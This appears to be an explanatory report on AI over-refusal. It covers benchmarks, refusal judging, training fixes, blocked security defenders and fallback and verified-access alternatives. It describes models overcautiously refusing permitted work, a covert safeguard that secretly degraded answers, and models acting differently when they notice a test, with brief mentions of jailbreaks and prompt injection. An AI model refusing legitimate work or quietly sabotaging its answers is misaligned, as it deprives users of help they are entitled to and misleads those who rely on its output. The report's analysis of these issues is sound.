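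| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 completed 28.7 percent of the permitted tasks, but some of its failures on the rest may be ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. The two Qwen rows suggest that caution causes most of the failures, at least for Qwen. The uncensored version has the same base model but completed 90 percent of the permitted tasks, so the original must have been able to do most of them. The uncensored version also let through about a third of the forbidden tasks.

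Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the permitted ones, which shows that a model can be less suspicious without becoming less safe. However, a language model simulated the tools in these tasks, and an automatic judge scored helpfulness from 0 to 3. The judge's scores were within one point of human raters' scores in 91 percent of comparisons, but the pass mark is 2, so a one-point difference can turn a failure into a pass.

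*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals directly in simulated conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol refused or needlessly restricted 7 percent of permitted tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 17 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 30 percent. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rate, 33 percent, and also carried out the most forbidden actions, 58 percent. A high refusal rate therefore does not always come with greater safety, and sometimes the model is just bad at distinguishing permitted tasks from forbidden ones.

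The researchers call these results preliminary, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, completed 97 percent of benign tasks and over-refused 10 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so either they are shares of different sets of runs or some runs counted as both.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This misses refusals with unusual wording and wrongly counts answers that apologize and then help. Most researchers now use a judge, a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports false refusals measured with both methods.

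Judges use different rules to decide what counts as a refusal. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) asks its judge whether a model connected to tools refused to make a tool call. Empty replies and replies that steer the user to a legal alternative count as refusals, but replies that cite missing information or a technical fault do not. An agent that crashed and returned nothing would therefore count as having refused, while one that reported the crash would not.

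AgentHarm's scorer counts a whole run as refused if any one message is a refusal, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent that declines to email a customer's home address but arranges the delivery another way and finishes the job would get the same mark as an agent that declined at the start.

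Agents also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its judge could count "I don't have the necessary tool" as a refusal, just like an objection to harm. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a related judging error. In 336 of its 1,024 test items, the user asked for information that the agent's tool didn't provide. When agents said so, the judge marked their truthful explanations as unfaithful because it couldn't see the list of tools. On the remaining items, the rate of unfaithful refusals was between 0 and 1.74 percent. According to the paper, showing judges the tool list would probably change published over-refusal rates.

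Measurements of refusal can also overlook inaction. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), the model Command-R called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so the low rate does not show that the model was cautious. It also called tools for only 40 percent of benign requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. A judge looking for refusal messages might find few in the other 60 percent, even though the user got no action there.

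The two newest benchmarks handle this better because they check what the agent did. Asif and colleagues compare the tool records with the rules in force at each step, have people review the judge's uncertain verdicts, and put runs that broke down in a separate category. Yang and colleagues count an over-refusal only if a safe next step was still available when the agent stopped.

### Training models to refuse less

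Lu and colleagues offer an explanation of why safety training causes false refusals. Training a model to refuse a toxic prompt *x* changes its parameters, and those changes also affect its answer to any other prompt *x*′. The size of the effect is roughly

change in P(refusal | *x*′) ∝ K(*x*′, *x*),

where K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to a change in its parameters. The researchers took 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only sounded toxic and 25 ordinary ones, and tracked K during training. K between the first two groups was high from the start and stayed high. The model therefore learned to refuse both, and for a while even an ordinary question about hurricanes had a refusal probability of about 10 percent.

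To reduce false refusals, Lu and colleagues add a stage called contrastive refinement before ordinary safety training. The model processes 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound toxic. Training pushes the activations of the two groups apart at one of the model's middle layers, focusing mostly on the pairs that are hardest to separate. Lu and colleagues report fewer false refusals, with safety preserved and little loss of general ability. However, the 250 harmless prompts are XSTest's safe prompts, and XSTest is also one of their five tests of over-refusal. Improvement on XSTest could come partly from memorizing its prompts, so the other four tests are better evidence.

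Wu and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 prompts from their breeding program, paired with suitable answers. The model made up to 30 percent fewer false refusals than one trained on the next-best data. With training on pairs of better and worse answers, the reduction was 46 percent. When a system prompt also told the model to refuse unsafe instructions, the reductions fell to 14 and 40 percent. They found no overall loss of safety.

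For agents, Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned about permissions so far. Across ten systems, agents completed an average of 18.2 percentage points more of the permitted tasks that looked risky, and safely handled 5.4 points more of the forbidden tasks. Safety got worse in two of the ten systems. After MOSAIC's training, Phi-4 refused fewer benign tasks but also fewer harmful ones.

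All these methods change the answering model or its reasoning, so a separate moderator still needs its own harmless examples, like those Anthropic generated from its list of permitted content.

### Why tests and live traffic disagree

Refusal rates on these tests overstate how often models refuse everyday requests, because researchers choose prompts that models tend to refuse. Wu and colleagues' program selects prompts only on that basis. Few everyday requests resemble them. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 26 percent of graduate-level chemistry questions but added less than half a percentage point to refusals in ordinary traffic. Test scores are useful for comparing models, or for estimating how often a model will refuse someone who asks similar questions.

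Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. Feng and colleagues studied reasoning models that sometimes remark, "This appears to be a test." Earlier research had linked such remarks to more refusals. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the internal signals behind the remarks in one model, QwQ-32B, it refused less, even in runs where it wouldn't have made such a remark. Their prompts came from tests of harmful requests, so the effect on benign requests is unknown. If the effect is the same for benign requests, tests overstate false refusals for this reason too.

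Live rates are hard to compare with each other because companies count different things. Suppose 100 people each hold 10 sessions of 20 queries, and the moderator wrongly refuses 10 of the 20,000 queries.

| Who gets the 10 false refusals | Share of queries | Share of sessions | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different people | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |
| One person, in ten sessions | 0.05% | 1% | 1% |
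| One person, in one session | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |

A company could truthfully advertise the rate in the first column while a tenth of its customers had a complaint. In general, if every session has *n* queries and the rate per query is *q*, the rate per session lies between *q* and *n* × *q*. It is close to *n* × *q* when flags are rare and scattered, and falls toward *q* when they are concentrated in a few sessions.

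Anthropic's two best-known figures use different units. Its weapons moderator for Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05 percent of queries, while Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5 percent of sessions. The hundredfold gap therefore doesn't measure how strict the safeguards were relative to each other. If sessions had 20 queries each, 5 percent of sessions could mean as little as 0.25 percent of queries. The safeguards also covered different subjects, and both figures include correct flags.

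False refusals cluster by subject, so most people never see one, while a few see them constantly. The bottom two rows of the table are therefore more realistic than the top one.

### Security defenders

The best-measured group is people who defend computer systems. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2 percent of them.

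The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5 percent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. Saying "I'm on the blue team", the usual term for defenders, didn't help. Models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that claimed authorization, but only 13.7 percent of those prompts after the researchers reworded them to remove the claim. These refusals have some basis, since an attacker can type the same words. But an agent built for security work usually has a system prompt that describes its authority, and this result suggests that the description could make refusals more likely.

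The 12.2 percent figure is a poor guide to today's models for several reasons. The three models date from 2024, and their refusal rates were 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases and also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional, so some responses counted as refusals gave partial help. Judging from the published rates, only about one prompt in twenty contained the sensitive words, and about as few claimed authorization. The models wrote the refusals themselves, so the study doesn't measure refusals by separate moderators.

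### A blocked investigation

In August 2026, a Russian news site reported that AI models had refused to help investigate a real attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident") (Antipov, 2026), draws on a post about the incident that Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, had published the day before. Talos wasn't involved in the incident.

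Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) gives a first-hand account of false refusals. An AI agent system had broken into the company's servers, and the security team wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours instead of the usual days.

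The story changed as others retold it. Talos adds that the switch delayed the response, which is plausible, but Hugging Face mentions no delay. Fortune (2026) describes one unnamed model from a US company, while Hugging Face wrote of several models and providers. Antipov names Claude Opus and Claude Fable and credits an official analysis of the incident, but the July disclosure names no provider. The core of the story is still well documented because the victim described it in a formal disclosure. Few people would dispute that a company may investigate a break-in on its own servers.

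OpenAI said on July 21 that the attacking agents were its own and it had since admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

### Developers, scientists and patients

The evidence about developers who fix their own code is mostly anecdotal, like the Reddit post from June. More recently, techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how a product engineer asked Claude Code in November for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer objected to the identity check and the wait of several business days for an exemption, and had a newer GLM model confirm and fix the flaw instead.

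Complaints like this are consistent with one another, and Anthropic's published rules allow users to fix their own code. But satisfied users seldom write blog posts, so anecdotes can't show how common such refusals are. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the problem isn't limited to Anthropic, since GPT-5.5 completed no more of the permitted tasks inside Codex than alone.

Vals AI, an outside company that tests models on work-related tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions at launch. Judging from the medical questions that Anthropic unblocked in August, the refusals affected patients and clinicians as well as researchers. A patient asking about a test result still got an answer if the app passed the question to the weaker model, but not if the software connected directly to Fable 5 without a fallback.

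### Refusals in tests of Claude Fable 5

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the same safeguards made Fable 5 difficult to evaluate. Claude Code recorded each switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Testers who used the API got a refusal and had to either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the refusal as a wrong answer.

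That choice affected some results much more than others, as Vals AI found by scoring the model both ways. On its overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, it lowered the score from 93 to 56 percent, as mentioned earlier, and the model's rank from second to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6 percent of the test.

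Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, counted the answers from the weaker model, Opus 4.8. That model received about 8 percent of the tasks in the tester's main index, mostly science questions, and Fable 5 still ranked first. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent. The published pass rates imply a refusal rate of only 15 percent, as worked out earlier, so the evaluators probably used different sets of tasks for the refusal rate and the pass rates.

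The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its reasoning puzzles secret, declined to run a verified test because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles for 30 days.

Both ways of scoring are valid. A score with fallback measures what a customer of the combined service gets, while a score that counts refusals as failures measures what a program without a fallback gets. Neither measures Fable 5's own ability on the refused questions, and both can change whenever Anthropic adjusts its moderator.

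### Attackers with unguarded models

Critics argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, and Talos makes this case most fully. It says criminals can download a capable model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that does, while most companies rent a guarded model and have to accept its rules. Every refusal in the middle of an attack therefore delays the defender but not the attacker. Talos adds that these refusals used to be worth accepting because guarded models were much better, but that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

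Developers reply that their best models can do things no other model can. Lopez Research (2026) quotes Anthropic's position that models as capable as Mythos need stronger cybersecurity safeguards before a general release. Some test results support the developers' claim about capability. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, cites a benchmark from May in which agents tried to turn 898 known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times. Every other combination of model and agent succeeded fewer than 15 times, so an attacker who switched to one of those would have produced far fewer working attacks.

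Some attackers still use guarded models. AsiaOne reports that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defense, which makes AI companies wary of relaxing the rules for anyone who claims to be a defender.

The Hugging Face case provides evidence for both sides. When the company wrote its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it and suspected either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one. The attack actually came from an unreleased OpenAI model running with its safeguards turned off for a test. That supports the developers, because it shows what a leading model can do without a guardrail. Willison concludes instead that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

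How much a refusal protects against attackers depends on the task. GLM-5.2 could analyze the attack log, so when the models the defenders had chosen first refused to do it, they withheld nothing from attackers and left the defenders to use another model. Refusing to write a new exploit withholds more, because in May only a few models could do that often. The critics are therefore right about requests to explain, analyze or repair, which weaker models already handle well, but the developers have a good case for withholding skills that only their newest models have. That case weakens as downloadable models improve, and the May results are already half a year old.

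## What can be done instead of refusing outright

When an agent refuses outright, an honest user gets nothing, an attacker gets almost nothing, and the agent's task ends. The table compares the alternatives on those three points.

| Alternative | What a benign user gets | What a malicious user gains | What happens to an agent's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model | What the weaker model would tell anyone | It continues, with less skill |
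| Safe completion | The harmless part of the answer | General information, sometimes more | It continues if the harmless part is enough |
| Asking the user | The full result, after a delay | The full result, if they lie | It waits for a reply |
| Fewer permissions | Whatever the agent can do without risky tools | Text, but no outside actions | It continues in part |
| Verified access | Full help in one field, after approval | Little, without a verified account | It continues with fewer stops |
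| Silent weakening | A worse answer, with no notice | A worse answer, with no notice | It continues, perhaps on bad work |

### Fallback to a weaker model

Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5 has worked on a web shop for an hour when it reads a log of an attempted break-in, and the moderator flags the next model call. If the call included a fallback setting, Anthropic's servers send the same request to a second model and return that model's answer in a single response. The developer can let Anthropic choose the second model based on the refusal category, or name up to three models for the servers to try in order.

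The second model receives the whole conversation, including tool results, and continues any streamed answer that the flag cut off. If the program asked for the complete answer at once, the servers discard the partial text and the second model starts over.

Fable 5's private reasoning doesn't carry over, because Opus models can't read it. If Fable 5 worked out ten steps earlier why it should leave a certain file alone, but never wrote the reason in its visible text, the Opus model won't have that reason.

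Opus 4.8, the first fallback model for Fable 5, was considered safer because it lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An attacker who triggers a fallback also gains nothing new, because anyone can use Opus directly. This holds only while the fallback model has suitable safeguards of its own, and fallback models are getting stronger. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

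An honest user usually loses much less when a weaker model takes over than when the request is refused. On the agent benchmark described earlier, the weaker model's pass rate was about five percentage points below Fable 5's, though the two models handled different tasks.

Later turns stay with the second model for about an hour, so one false flag can lower the quality of everything that follows. If the programmer moves on from the log to the shop's page layout, the weaker model does the layout too. To recognize the conversation, Anthropic's servers store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the earlier messages, rather than the messages themselves. Starting a new conversation without the flagged text should bring Fable 5 back.

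People who use Claude directly see a message saying that a less powerful model is responding, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. A program receives the name of the model that answered and a marker showing where one model took over from the other and why. Later turns that go straight to the second model carry no marker, because no model declined them. A developer who counts only markers might therefore record one fallback in a session where the weaker model handled the last 40 turns. The list of attempts attached to each response gives the right count.

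Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that fallback can't be turned on for a whole account or session. Each request has to include the setting, so subagents' requests need it too. Only the refused agent changes models. In the earlier example of ten subagents reviewing code, Fable 5 would write nine of the reviews, and the weaker model would review the folder with the serious flaw.

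Switching models in a long conversation is normally expensive because the new model has to process and store the whole history. Anthropic charges at least 125 percent of the base price for this, compared with 10 percent for history the current model has already stored. For a history of 50,000 tokens, switching raises the charge from the base price of 5,000 tokens to that of at least 62,500. After a fallback, Anthropic charges the lower rate.

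Some refusals have no fallback. If a request asks the model to reproduce its hidden reasoning, Anthropic doesn't recommend a second model and tells developers to change the prompt instead. The cause is often innocent, such as a form with a "reasoning" field for the model to fill in. A weaker model probably wouldn't help because Anthropic wants to keep that model's reasoning private too. The servers also provide no automatic fallback for batches or for the small Claude Haiku 5.5, so developers must resend those requests themselves.

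A fallback can also fail. If the second model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the program gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try later. This could affect many customers at once if a change to the moderator suddenly caused it to flag more often.

### Safe completion

Safe completion changes what the answering model is trained to write. Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into safe and unsafe, so small differences in wording can determine whether it answers or refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model that had refusal training. Two prompts asked for the same technical figures for igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the more direct one.

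OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. In the first of two training stages, a model receives a prompt and OpenAI's written policy on the subject, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model removes answers that break the policy. The model in training then learns to give the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. It learns to answer harmless requests fully, give only general guidance on restricted subjects, and refuse with a reason and an alternative when even general guidance would be unsafe.

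In the second stage, the model tries out answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The reward is

reward = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose complete instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Their reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, and a safe, general answer with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore does better by helping within the limits than by refusing. But multiplying the scores also leaves room for small violations. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.7 earns 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe one.

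OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behavior so that the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should withhold even information it would otherwise give.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways as well. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

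| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The first pair is better evidence for the method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with about the same safety. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, automatic graders also rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safety improved only on dual-use requests, so GPT-5's gain on malicious requests probably came from its other improvements.

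The controlled pair's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so adding safety advice to refusals could account for most of the increase.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the safe-completion test model was as safe as the model it was compared with and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Among the production models, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

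OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and a later outside test was less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. For dual-use requests, an automatic grader judged 52 percent of direct answers unsafe, and 58 percent of general answers that left out the working details. It judged only 19 percent unsafe when the models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. For example, a model asked how to get into a locked account might explain the provider's recovery process.

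These figures show that leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe. An attacker can still learn from an overview where a system is weak. The figures don't prove that general answers are as dangerous as direct ones, because models may give general answers mostly on the riskiest subjects.

Small changes in wording can still affect whether a model answers safely. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five versions of every dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53 percent of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21 percent, and the rest were mixed. Of the 20 models, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, gave safe help most often. When it answered unsafely and was shown the prompt again, it often correctly identified the request as one that called for a limited answer or a refusal. A moderator that checks the output could catch some of these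 lapses, so a guardrail is still useful alongside safe completion.

The study covered single questions, not agents. An agent could apply the same idea by doing the permitted part of a job and listing what it left out. If asked to prove that a shop's login can be broken, it might fix the weakness and test the fix without writing a working attack. It would have to report the omission in a form that software can read.

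### Asking the user

An agent can ask what an ambiguous request is for. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become more useful when users clarify their intentions over several turns. Qwen3-Next-80B ended up with the most useful answers, but its harmfulness score rose by 2.4. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by a quarter as much, but it recovered less of its usefulness. GPT-5-mini's later answers partly repeated its earlier ones.

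When an agent asks for the reason behind a request, an attacker can give the same explanation as an honest user. Explanations don't always help honest users either. In the study of security defenders by Campbell and colleagues, models refused more often when a prompt claimed authorization. Questions are more useful for clearing up misunderstandings, as when an agent asks, "This is the only backup. Should I still delete it?"

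Willison (2026) describes how an agent for Datasette, a database tool, asks the user a question. The agent pauses its turn and shows the user a form. The program saves the unanswered question, so the conversation survives a server restart. Once the user replies, the tool that asked runs again from the beginning with the saved answer. Willison advises developers to have a tool ask before it changes anything, because it would otherwise make the same change twice.

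The same agent needs a person's approval to save a database query. It shows the user the full query, its proposed name and who will be able to see it, and saves nothing until the user clicks yes. A person can't judge a request to "save a query" or "send an email" without seeing the contents.

Approval works well against prompt injections and the agent's own mistakes. In the inbox example, the worker would recognize a request to forward the phishing email to the security team and reject one to enter a password. Approval does not stop a malicious user, who will approve the harmful action.

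Asking for approval also depends on people reading what they approve. If an agent asked before each of 200 tool calls and each answer took five seconds, the user would spend almost 17 minutes approving them. After 199 harmless requests, many people would probably approve the last one without looking. Asking only when the moderator flags something would be less tiring, and the user could dismiss a false alarm with a click instead of losing the whole task.

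### Continuing with fewer permissions

An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. The program running it can instead take away the tools that send, delete or pay, and leave the ones that only read. The email assistant could then finish its summary and warn about the phishing message, but it couldn't open the link or send anything.

Withdrawing a tool limits the damage an injection can do, although planted text might still distort the summary. It's much less useful when the user is the attacker and wants text, such as the code for ransomware, because the harm is in the answer. It can also leave a task half done, like the garden shop's order, unless the program waits until any paired changes are complete or undone.

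### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved users do security work that their moderators would otherwise block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the company's program, now called Daybreak, as a framework based on identity and trust. The table compares the rules the two companies published in late 2026.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
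|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organizations only | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Daybreak Red |
| Work covered by the first tier | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| Work covered by higher tiers | Penetration testing and writing exploits; in the top tier, testing systems such as power grids | Advanced security tests and controlled vulnerability research |
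| Newest models in the first tier | Included, up to Mythos 5.2 | Standard safeguards remain on GPT-6.2 |
| Checks on individuals | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity check, paid plan and hardware security key |
| Target time for a decision | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None given |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval brings no exemption |

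For an independent researcher, the most important difference is how the two companies handle their newest models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 even in its first tier, while OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 only for organizations with Daybreak Red. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government.

Two days is a short wait for planned work but far too long during an attack. Hugging Face finished analyzing its break-in within hours by switching to a downloadable model. A company that wants a verified account for emergencies has to apply in advance. Anthropic says Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand.

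Users can also lose their approval. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, then asked them to apply again with no guarantee of acceptance. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Approved users can still run into refusals, sometimes because nobody has turned on the access, which is off by default in OpenAI's coding app.

A criminal could lie on an application or steal an approved account. The hardware keys and Anthropic's rule that organizations replace the passwords their programs use at least every seven days make theft harder. From December 15, Anthropic's first tier no longer allows long-lived passwords. Stored conversations let the company investigate misuse afterward, but they also require defenders to hand over sensitive material about their own weaknesses.

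Checking the user's identity doesn't protect against prompt injection. A verified user's agent can still encounter an attacker's instructions in the files it reads, and a more permissive moderator may be less likely to stop it from following them. Its tool calls need checks even when its operator is fully trusted.

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to Opus models while the company set up an access program with the US government. Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to selected institutions with OpenAI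 service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one safeguard that users couldn't see. Willison (2026) quotes the description of it in the model's system card, which reports on safety testing. When someone asked for help developing leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. Possible methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and using a lightly retrained version of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

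Researchers objected within hours of the release on June 9, 2026. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would be notified each time.

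Anthropic argued, in a defense Willison also quotes, that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way past it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which would let the company release the model sooner with very few false positives. The argument is partly right, because attackers do learn from refusals. But a customer who receives a weakened answer by mistake can't know to report it, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding its errors. At 0.03 percent, the safeguard would have affected about 300 requests in every million.

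A hidden safeguard is especially bad for an agent's operator. Suppose an agent is building a small language model for a hospital, and the moderator mistakes this for work on a competing product. The agent receives a poor design, builds the next 50 steps on it and then spends a day looking for a bug. The operator's software receives only replies that look successful, so nothing triggers it to switch models or call a person. A visible flag would let it do either immediately.

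Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the category. The category remains on Anthropic's list of reasons for refusal, and the company acknowledges that it can also catch benign machine learning work. Anthropic also warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false positives while it refined the moderator.

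### When to refuse anyway

A flat refusal is still the best choice when any useful answer would be harmful and a weaker model could supply one. Someone who asks for help extorting a hospital should get no help from any model. When a user states malicious intent, OpenAI's policy calls for a polite refusal, and Anthropic prohibits such requests even for verified security teams.

Refusing a single action also makes sense when the action is irreversible and nobody is available to approve it. If an agent working overnight proposes to delete a company's only backup, the program should block the deletion and let the rest of the job continue where it can. A mistaken block delays the work by a few hours, which is less harmful than possibly losing the backup for good.

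Programs often handle a clear refusal better than a partial answer, which they may treat as complete. If a hospital's software is checking for drug interactions, a refusal code lets it alert the doctor that the check failed.

A bank that has tested and approved only one model for reading loan applications may not want another to take over halfway through if that model refuses. Anthropic lets developers restrict this fallback to models they have chosen or leave it off. If the bank leaves it off, its software gets the refusal and can pass the application to an employee.
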